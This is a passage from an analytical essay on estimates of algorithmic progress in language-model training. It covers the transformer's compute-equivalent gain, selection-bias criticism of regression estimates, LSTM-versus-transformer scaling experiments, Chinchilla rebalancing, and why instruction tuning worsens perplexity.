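The 22,000-fold total extrapolates a halving time of 7.5 months over nine years, and Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The 9.6-fold gain is also partly an extrapolation, because it applies to a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, while about 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. At 10²² FLOP the estimated gain is 8.4-fold, but we can learn little from that small difference about how the transformer's advantage grows with scale, because the formula assumes the same percentage reduction in loss at every size. Researchers have tested this directly by training LSTMs and transformers side by side.

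Other changes that arrived with the transformer may also have affected the estimate. Around the time of the first GPT models, developers switched from splitting text into whole words to splitting it into pieces of words. In one LSTM from before GPT-2, this switch alone cut perplexity by about 30 percent. The transformer's estimated effect is about half as large, since a 5.4 percent drop in loss cuts perplexity by about 15 percent for a model with a perplexity of 20. Ho and colleagues found that adding vocabulary size to the formula barely changed the overall halving time, but they did not report how it affected the transformer's estimated gain.

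The study did not control for context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use, and this could bias the estimate in either direction. Transformers make better use of long contexts than recurrent networks do, so a test with longer passages might show a bigger gain. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60 percent as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

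Ho and colleagues also consider their method unreliable for estimating the effect of a single innovation like this one. Most of the other formulas gave similar gains, but three gave much larger ones. Still, the estimate is close to the ninefold gain over GNMT, which comes from a different task and method. A roughly tenfold gain is a reasonable guess for the transformer, although the agreement may be partly luck.

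The usual way of dividing credit between algorithms and compute does not show this gain. Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley values from the standard fit, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for vision. For the step from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer, they gave 83 percent of the credit to larger size and 18 percent to better use of data (figures are rounded). As in the vision calculation, the 18 percent is only what two years of average progress would have contributed, regardless of what developers invented in those years.

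### Did progress speed up when the transformer arrived?

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress. They split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn, allowing a different rate on each side of the split. The median halving time was shorter after the split in all five cases, but the difference was small for every year except 2017, where it was very pronounced.

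The timing is weaker evidence of a transformer effect than it appears. Google researchers introduced the transformer in mid-2017, and the earliest GPT-type transformer in the data is from 2018. Splitting the data at the start of 2018 should therefore separate the periods before and after the transformer at least as cleanly as splitting it at the start of 2017. If the transformer had permanently raised the rate of progress, the increase should appear with either split, but the 2018 split shows only a slight increase.

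A one-time jump fits the pattern somewhat better. With a split in 2017, the jump falls well inside the later period and makes that whole period look fast. With a split in 2018, it falls close to the edge, where it affects the fitted slope less. But chance could also explain the result. Few models date from before 2017, so the early rate is very uncertain, and trying five split dates raises the odds that one of them gives a striking result by chance.

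Ho and colleagues find no strong evidence of a drastic speedup and add that their test could easily have missed a smaller one. The result still counts against the theory that the transformer was the last big idea and that progress slowed once developers had adopted it. If that were true, the rate after 2018 should be lower, but if anything it is slightly higher.

Their cross-check with the threshold method gives a different result. It covers 2019 to 2023, so it measures only progress after the transformer. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and for a later model, ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months. Both rates are slower than the 7.5-month average for the whole period, as one would expect if the transformer had sped up that average. But the preprint has halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months for three models from roughly the same years.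 With so few models, a correction to the data or a different choice of target can reverse the conclusion.

### Whitfill's criticism

All these fits assume that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption is hard to believe and can distort the estimated rate. He suggests, for example, that in 2025 Anthropic might have had better algorithms than xAI, and xAI better ones than university researchers.

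Differences between developers bias the regression if they are related to how much data and compute each developer used. They are related, because developers choose how much to use after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose a developer with excellent algorithms can beat its rivals with a modest dataset and stops there, while a weaker rival needs a huge dataset to keep up. The models with the most training text will then look only slightly better than the rest, so the regression will underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement over the years to better algorithms.

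The bias can also make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. If the developers with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the regression will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to data. Whitfill proves both results for a simplified formula with data alone, and says it is hard to know which case applies in practice.

He also ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, with the true rate of progress set at 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent a year when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ, and he advises against taking them too seriously.

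His most quoted number is a factor of nine, which is how much too high the preprint's rate of progress would be if β were its only error. The estimated rate is b divided by β, so a β that is too small makes progress look too fast. Experiments that keep the training method fixed, and so avoid the bias, give a β of about 0.37, while the preprint's is 0.04, and 0.37/0.04 is about nine. With the revised paper's β of 0.030, the factor would be about 12.

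Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One likely reason is that β in the experiments describes how quickly loss approaches E, a minimum above zero, while Ho and colleagues' formula has no such minimum. Without E, a curve flattening toward its minimum looks like one that was always shallow. They doubted this explanation because adding E hardly changed their exponents. But that was a weak test, because the fit put E at zero for WikiText-103, far from any realistic value. Ho and colleagues' own explanation is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look alike.

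The full correction also has implausible consequences. It would make the halving time nine times as long, or about six years, which is progress of 12 percent a year. The gain from 2014 to 2023 would shrink from 22,000-fold to threefold. The transformer's gain depends on the same exponents, so a similar correction would cut it from 9.6-fold to about 1.3-fold, even though the transformer matched GNMT's translation score with a ninth of the compute. Whitfill is right that the regression alone can't rule out a much slower rate, but the translation results make a correction of this size hard to accept.

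This criticism affects the estimated size of the transformer's gain more than the transformer's share of progress. If the exponents are wrong by a common factor, the logarithms of the transformer's gain and the total gain shrink in the same proportion, so the share stays at 23 percent.

Ho responded in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He agreed that the assumption of equal quality is "clearly false" and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the paper's code, but it made little difference to the numbers. Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, mainly because different methods give similar answers. He also points to gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He calculates that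 this implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

The agreement between methods is weaker support than it appears, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate from models that developers chose to build, including most of those Ho lists. The OpenAI example is better in one respect, since differences between developers can't explain a gap between two models from the same developer. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and its score includes gains from post-training, which the trend from 2012 to 2023 leaves out.

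The same mismatch affects comparisons with newer estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) treats Ho and colleagues' rate of about threefold a year as the standard figure and finds 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The newer figure includes post-training, so the gap between the two does not directly measure how much pre-training progress has sped up.

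### The trend with the transformer taken out

The most direct way to find out how much the transformer contributed to the trend would be to measure the trend without it. Ho and colleagues tried this by fitting their formula only to non-transformer models. In the preprint, this gave a halving time of 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months that the preferred formula gave for all models. This seems to show that progress would have been just as fast without the transformer.

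The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. It runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time means that algorithms got worse. Removing the transformers left only about half the data, and Ho and colleagues describe the result as extremely noisy. The revised paper gives no central estimate, only a 90 percent interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months, which excludes the earlier figure of 8.8 months. Neither version can show whether the trend holds without the transformer.

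Another approach is to keep all the models and look at the rate of progress that remains once the transformer has its own term. Neither version of the paper reports this halving time, but both list the fitted coefficients needed to calculate it. The halving time is shorter with the transformer term than without it, even though the term removes part of the progress and should therefore make it longer. The coefficients in the revised paper give about 3.4 months with the term and 6.6 without it, and those in the preprint give 5.7 and 8.7.

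This is probably a failure of the fit. In the revised paper, adding the term lowers β from 0.030 to 0.018, and dividing by a smaller β raises the estimated rate of progress. The same coefficients imply that models used their parameters about a third less efficiently each year, which is hard to believe. Nearly all transformers are recent and most are large, so it is hard for a regression to separate the effects of architecture, date and size.

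The paper's tests of predictive accuracy are more useful. Ho and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted each formula to the rest, and predicted the loss of the missing model. The table shows the lowest average squared error for four of the formulas.

| What the formula includes besides size and data | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.063 |
| Whether the model is a transformer | 0.057 |
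| Publication date | 0.047 |
| Both | 0.044 |

Adding the date improves the predictions a good deal even when the formula already gives transformers their own exponents α and β, instead of a fixed percentage reduction in loss. So something besides the transformer was also improving. Once the formula includes the date, adding the architecture helps only a little, as expected when nearly all the transformers come from the later years.

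Since the regression can't remove the transformer cleanly, the best available method is to divide out its contribution. Dividing the 22,000-fold gain over nine years by the transformer's 9.6-fold gain leaves about 2,300-fold, which lengthens the halving time from 7.5 months to 9.7. The table repeats this calculation for other halving times, including both ends of the 90 percent interval.

| Halving time with the transformer (months) | Total gain in nine years | Transformer's share | Halving time without it (months) |
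|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 6% | 2.1 |
| 6.1 | 210,000 | 18% | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 22,000 | 23% | 9.7 |
| 22 | 30 | 66% | 66 |

The usual estimate that the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the trend assumes a rate of progress in the middle of a very wide interval. The transformer's share would be very small if progress was very fast. If progress was slow, the transformer would account for most of the trend, and the rest of the field would have taken more than five years to halve the compute requirement once.

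The argument from precedent is stronger here than in image recognition. The transformer appeared during the measured period and affected the quantity that Ho and colleagues measured, and a gain of about tenfold must have raised the average rate. On the central estimates, it added about 29 percent a year to a rate that would otherwise have been about 2.4-fold. A forecaster who extends the eight-month trend therefore allows for one more breakthrough of the transformer's size every nine years, as long as it improves how well models predict text.

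## The transformer and Chinchilla scaling tested at different scales

Ho and colleagues' formula gives transformers the same percentage advantage at every size, so it can't show whether that advantage grows with training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it does by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. They also tried to work out how much each idea contributed to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. They conclude that most of the gain came from the transformer, and that much of it arrived years after 2017, as developers built bigger transformers.

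In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the innovations they studied had made training 6,930 times as efficient by 2023. Their latest revision lowers this to 3,360, though most discussions of the paper still use the older figures. The size of the change shows that the experiments determine the total only loosely, but the pattern is the same in both versions.

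### Small improvements that add up to little

To measure the smaller innovations, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which is a perplexity of about 200.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
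|---|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer | Normalizing them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW (a rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU (the nonlinear step in each layer) | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

These gains are generally smaller than those that the inventors of such techniques reported, which supports Hernandez and Brown's suspicion of inventors' figures.

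The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the components' separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Apparently the old components work better with each other than with new ones, so replacing them one at a time exaggerates what each new one contributes.

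However, the size of this discrepancy depends on how one analyzes the experiments. The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training runs instead, the modern transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplication would then predict a total of a little under 8, which is not far from the measured 5.9.

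They did not test mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, so a developer can add parameters without adding much compute. They estimated its gain at no more than about twofold, based on other researchers' results. They also left out better ways of splitting text into tokens, which are hard to compare because changing the tokens changes what the loss means.

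### The gap between LSTMs and transformers

For the main experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. They trained all the models on the same web-text dataset, with 40 tokens per parameter, and set learning rates separately for each architecture.

The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 80). The Retro transformer improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one, so transformers seem to improve faster than the LSTM because of the original design rather than later refinements.

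A short derivation shows why the gap grows. Gundlach and colleagues look at reducible loss, the part of the loss above the minimum that no model can avoid, which they set at 1.9. Suppose that an LSTM with training compute C has a reducible loss of P/C^a, and that a transformer with training compute T has one of Q/T^b. P and Q are constants, and a and b describe how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The two models perform equally well when

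P/C^a = Q/T^b

Solving for the transformer's compute gives

T = (Q/P)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's:

C/T = (P/Q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain rises with compute as long as both curves hold. The fitted values are a = 0.067 for the LSTM and b = 0.093 for the modern transformer. The gain therefore grows as C^0.28, which means it nearly doubles when LSTM compute increases tenfold.

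Developers no longer train LSTMs with their compute budgets, so it is often more useful to express the gain in terms of the transformer's compute, T. The gain then grows as T^(b/a − 1), or about T^0.39, and rises 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in T. The measured gaps fit this relationship. The transformer needed roughly 27 times as much compute to reduce its loss from 5.3 to 4.4, which should multiply the gain by 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28.

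Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes these exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, who also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. But in 2022, Bansal and colleagues found that loss falls with more data at about the same rate for transformers and LSTM-transformer hybrids.

### One invention that looks like years of progress

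Suppose that developers switch to the transformer when its gain over the LSTM is tenfold. After that, they invent nothing and increase their training compute by a factor of 4.2 a year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models. The table applies the fitted exponents and lists compute as a multiple of the first transformer's.

| Years after the switch | Newest transformer's compute | Compute an LSTM would need to match it | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the first transformer's design |
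|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 540 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | 310 | 29,000 | 93 | 1 |
| 6 | 5,500 | 1.6 million | 280 | 1 |

Algorithmic progress can be correctly calculated against different reference algorithms, and the measured rate depends on which one is used. Efficiency rises by 75 percent a year, a halving time of 15 months, when each new model is compared with an LSTM, but there is no measured algorithmic progress when it is compared with the first transformer.

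Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with a series of ever larger modern transformers that use mixture of experts. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but the gain over dense transformers, which send every token through the whole network, stays at twofold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a reason to doubt the estimate of zero. Two later papers found that the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute. One puts the advantage at sevenfold for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP. They disagree about its size, but either result would mean some growth relative to dense transformers too.

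A rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs a reference algorithm, but published rates rarely include one. The reference matters for forecasts. If a forecaster estimates that a future system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train with today's transformers, the 63 percent a year that transformers gain on LSTMs does not reduce that figure, because the estimate already assumes a transformer.

### How much of the trend is the transformer?

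Gundlach and colleagues estimated each innovation's share of historical progress by extending their curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, roughly 10²² FLOP.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All innovations studied | 3,360 | 100% |

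Chinchilla rebalancing divides compute better between parameters and training text. Its gain also depends on scale, and with it included, scale-dependent innovations account for 88 percent of the total. MIT FutureTech's plain-language summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that what looks like algorithmic progress may come more from growing compute than from many small innovations.

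The total of 3,360 is smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The real gap is larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treat both totals as gains from 2012 to 2023, but the 22,000 covers only the nine years from 2014. Over 11 years, a halving time of eight months would give a gain of more than 90,000. Gundlach and colleagues also use a generic LSTM of a kind available in 2012, so nothing researchers learned about LSTM design before the transformer counts as progress. Better data, better tokens and many small ideas could explain part of the gap. Ho and colleagues' total could also be too high, as Whitfill argues.

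The transformer's share differs much more between the two papers. It made up about a fifth of the progress in Ho and colleagues' estimate and makes up nearly three-quarters here. The method explains part of the difference. The regression treats the transformer's advantage over the LSTM as a fixed percentage, so if the advantage grows with model size, the extra improvement is attributed to something else. Because large models are mostly recent, much of the improvement from building bigger transformers can be attributed to publication date.

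Steven Byrnes takes this reasoning furthest in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he calls the eight-month halving time "mostly a weird artifact" of the method. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. This estimate excludes gains from better data, longer context and training for reasoning, which he puts in separate categories. He stresses that he has no experience training language models.

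As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, a small language model from 2026 that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat about $73, so the cost halved about every nine months, in line with the usual trend. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better learning algorithms for only 5. A fast fall in cost is therefore compatible with slow progress in the algorithms. Both models are transformers, so the comparison does not involve LSTMs.

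Byrnes also suspects double counting in Amodei's estimate that algorithms now improve about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers bring it back to 60. Amodei might count the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider would see only that the company had more chips and used them as well as before, and would already have counted the growth as compute.

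One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the regression can separate the effect of time from that of compute, because Ho and colleagues' data include models of many sizes from each period. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the regression should show no progress. But the commenter added that time and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

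Ho and colleagues' own tests partly support this objection, because including the publication date improved their predictions even when they gave transformers separate exponents. But the tests can't determine how much of the progress was independent of scale, so the evidence doesn't establish Byrnes's "mostly". Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents change over time. These predicted almost as well as their preferred formula, so the data are compatible with either steady improvement at every scale or improvement that depends on scale.

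Forethought estimates that progress would look slower if compute had stayed fixed. With the first version's figures, efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the compute that leading models actually used, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rises only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain again comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

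If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, the trend includes more of the transformer's contribution than the argument from precedent requires, covering both the jump in 2017 and the growing advantage that followed. But the same result weakens the argument's assumption about how often breakthroughs arrive. A trend made up of many independent advances would be decent evidence that more are coming, but if one invention supplied most of it, the trend is closer to a single observation. Any part of the gain that comes from building bigger transformers will also stop growing when compute stops growing.

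### Chinchilla scaling

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. They found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as big and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

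Two years later, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion as compute increases. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as big and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU.

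Chinchilla was therefore trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on fewer than two. The best ratio varies, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that better data lower it.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the earlier mistake mainly to the learning rate schedule. Developers lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a model reaches its best loss only if the schedule ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made short runs look less effective than they were. The best runs at small budgets are short, so the bias was strongest there. It made the best model for a small budget seem smaller than it was, so the best size seemed to grow faster with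 budget than it does.

Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters. According to later research summarized by Gundlach and colleagues, this was another cause, along with two technical choices. Kaplan and colleagues left vocabulary parameters out of their count, and they used a fixed warm-up, an initial phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should finish training after one billion tokens, before the warm-up ends.

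To convert the correction into a compute-equivalent gain, Ho and colleagues calculated the lowest loss that the Kaplan law allows for each of a range of compute budgets. They then calculated how much compute would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law and divided the original budget by that amount. The gain is 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold at the scale of PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters.

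Gundlach and colleagues instead assume that the Chinchilla law is true and that developers' only mistake was to split their compute as Kaplan and colleagues advised. In the Gundlach formula, the two rules nearly coincide around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching to the Chinchilla rule gains almost nothing there. The gain is about sevenfold by 10²³ FLOP, and beyond that it grows roughly with the square root of compute.

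At PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this formula gives a gain of about 26 instead of 4. But that assumes a developer who follows the old rule exactly, with 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens, and Google's developers did not go that far. Putting each model's actual size and amount of training data into Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula gives a better estimate of the waste.

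| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Approximate gain from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

So the correction gave the developers of the largest models a gain of about three- to sixfold, comparable to Ho and colleagues' estimate of the gain from the transformer.

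It is unclear whether the Chinchilla correction was a breakthrough. In Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition, it adds nothing to the total gain. They measured the transformer's gain with a good split of compute between model size and data, then divided it by 3.7 to imitate the Kaplan rule, and the Chinchilla correction restores that factor. If Kaplan and colleagues had got the rule right in 2020, the transformer's gain would be about 1,300-fold instead of 352-fold, and the total would still be 3,360-fold.

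The same is roughly true of a long historical trend. The faulty rule for splitting compute between model size and data dates from 2020, and Chinchilla corrected it in 2022, so a trend measured from 2014 to 2023 includes both the efficiency lost and the efficiency regained. These cancel out unless developers before 2020 were splitting their compute just as badly. A trend measured from 2021 includes only the regained efficiency, which makes progress look faster.

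There is still a case for counting Chinchilla scaling as algorithmic progress. Developers in 2022 could suddenly reach the same loss with a fraction of the compute, and it took research to show them how. Byrnes points out that the mistake it corrected hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and that finding the mistake required many expensive runs. On that view, researchers corrected the mistake soon after it began to matter. Other such mistakes probably exist, and a forecast should include some average rate of correcting them. But Chinchilla scaling is a weak precedent for reasoning models, because it changed how much text developers used without changing the kind of training.

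### Can small experiments settle the question?

The most obvious weakness in Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition is how far it extrapolates. Their largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of thumb, and they extend the LSTM curve to about 100,000 times as much compute. Even the 29-fold gap seems to rest partly on extrapolation, since the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

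Extrapolating this far turns small errors in the exponents into large errors in the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25 percent in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held no measured loss fixed. They consider the narrower range more meaningful because the wider one also changes the losses they observed. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the gain in every case, so the shares are more reliable than the total.

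The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have hardly studied large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues followed a respected recipe from 2017 and checked that a second layer made their LSTM worse, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. One adjustment they did make, turning off dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network during training), lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, that is worth about eight times the compute, as much as the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer at a loss of 5.3. They also left out LSTM variants from after 2018.

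Limiting passages to 128 tokens probably also favored the LSTM, because it gave transformers little opportunity to benefit from their better use of long contexts.

Gundlach and colleagues also misstate the estimate they dispute. They contrast their modest small-scale gains with a 60-fold gain from the transformer, which they attribute to Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2-fold gain in their preprint, and the larger number is a 61-fold translation result that they quoted from Hernandez and Brown. With the correct estimate, the two papers roughly agree about small models but disagree at 2023 levels of compute, where Gundlach and colleagues' figure, 352-fold, is far higher.

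The translation results allow a rough test of the fitted curves for the LSTM and the Retro transformer at intermediate scales. At Seq2Seq's training budget of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the curves imply a gain of about 56, and the transformer's actual gain over Seq2Seq was 61. At GNMT's budget of 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the curves imply a gain of about 76, but the actual gain over GNMT was only 9.

The difference may be due to attention, which GNMT used and Seq2Seq did not. A plain LSTM is a fair stand-in for the best systems of 2014 but not for those of 2016. If attention does explain the difference, some of the 352-fold gain came from attention, which developers had adopted before the transformer. Two results from a different task can't prove this, but they are the only ones here from near the middle of the extrapolation.

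*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also uses translation to estimate the transformer's gain, and puts it at 20- to 50-fold. The lower figure compares the smaller 2017 transformer with the best earlier English-to-French system, which took 23 times as much compute. The higher figure compares the larger transformer with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that work together. An ensemble takes several times the compute of a single model for a modest improvement, so the 50-fold figure probably overstates the gain from the architecture.

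They divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit at large scales, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They class the transformer as compute-dependent but did not test it. They tested other techniques by adding them one at a time to a GPT-2-style model, which they trained at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

| Technique | Their classification | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
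|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means that the technique made training less efficient. Both compute-dependent techniques did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither was an improvement even there. More surprisingly, the combined gain from their "independent" techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to extrapolate from, but the result suggests that some gains shrink with scale, a possibility that Ho and colleagues had also raised. If so, a trend measured on small models could include improvements that do little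 for large ones.

Ho, replying in Epoch AI's newsletter, accepts much of Gundlach and colleagues' case. He thinks scale-dependent gains are an important reason measured progress has been so fast, and that almost all existing estimates, including his own, are misleading because they ignore such gains. But he hesitates to rely on one paper that extrapolates so far, and would like to see the experiment repeated with much more compute. He also notes that the paper includes no tests of data quality.

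Ho's other objection draws on his observation in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If progress came mainly from building bigger transformers, it should have slowed whenever training compute stopped growing quickly. He thinks better data are the likelier explanation for the improvement.

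## Breakthroughs the pre-training trend leaves out: instruction tuning, prompting and better data

The transformer raised the measured rate of progress because it predicts text better than LSTMs do. Several other major advances of the same years did not improve text prediction. Ho and colleagues left out techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, improvements to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, selected dataset) and search-based methods.

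### How a model can get better while its perplexity gets worse

After pre-training alone, a model continues text instead of answering requests. If a user types a quiz question, the model may well produce another one, because web pages often list quiz questions one after another. Instruction tuning fixes this by fine-tuning the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes a 137-billion-parameter model that was tuned this way and tested on kinds of tasks left out of the tuning. With no solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

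Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains a model on people's preferences among its outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first tuned GPT-3 on responses that contractors had written. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which has the same architecture.

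None of this has to lower perplexity, and in practice it tends to raise it. A model gets a low perplexity by spreading probability across everything that people might plausibly write next, whereas a helpful assistant has to commit to one kind of reply. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models tuned with RLHF give their most likely next token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average when they continue their own text, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. The tuned models were consistently worse at predicting nine collections of text, including chat data, and further training on those collections did not close the gap.

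On WikiText-103, one of the datasets Ho and colleagues used, *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports a perplexity of 12.66 for a small version of Meta's Llama 2 and about 17.04 for its chat version. The chat version's loss is 12 percent higher, a difference more than twice the reduction that Ho and colleagues credit to the transformer. Taken literally, their regression implies that the chat model is 70 to 90 times less efficient than the original, even though nearly anyone who wanted a question answered would choose the chat model.

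Perplexity can be misleading even within a single fine-tuning run. *LIMA* (2023) reports that the model's answers improved as its perplexity on held-out question-and-answer posts got worse, so the researchers chose the best version by hand.

Chain-of-thought prompting can't affect perplexity, because it leaves the model unchanged. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples that showed the intermediate steps before each question. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but it helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. They also had models write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, to test whether extra computation alone would help, and scores were about the same as with ordinary prompting.

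These advances are counted only in the sense that they date from between 2012 and 2023. Alexander's list of four breakthroughs includes one of them, chatbots trained on human feedback, so the eight-month halving time does not measure the gains from at least one of the four.

### What these techniques were worth in training compute

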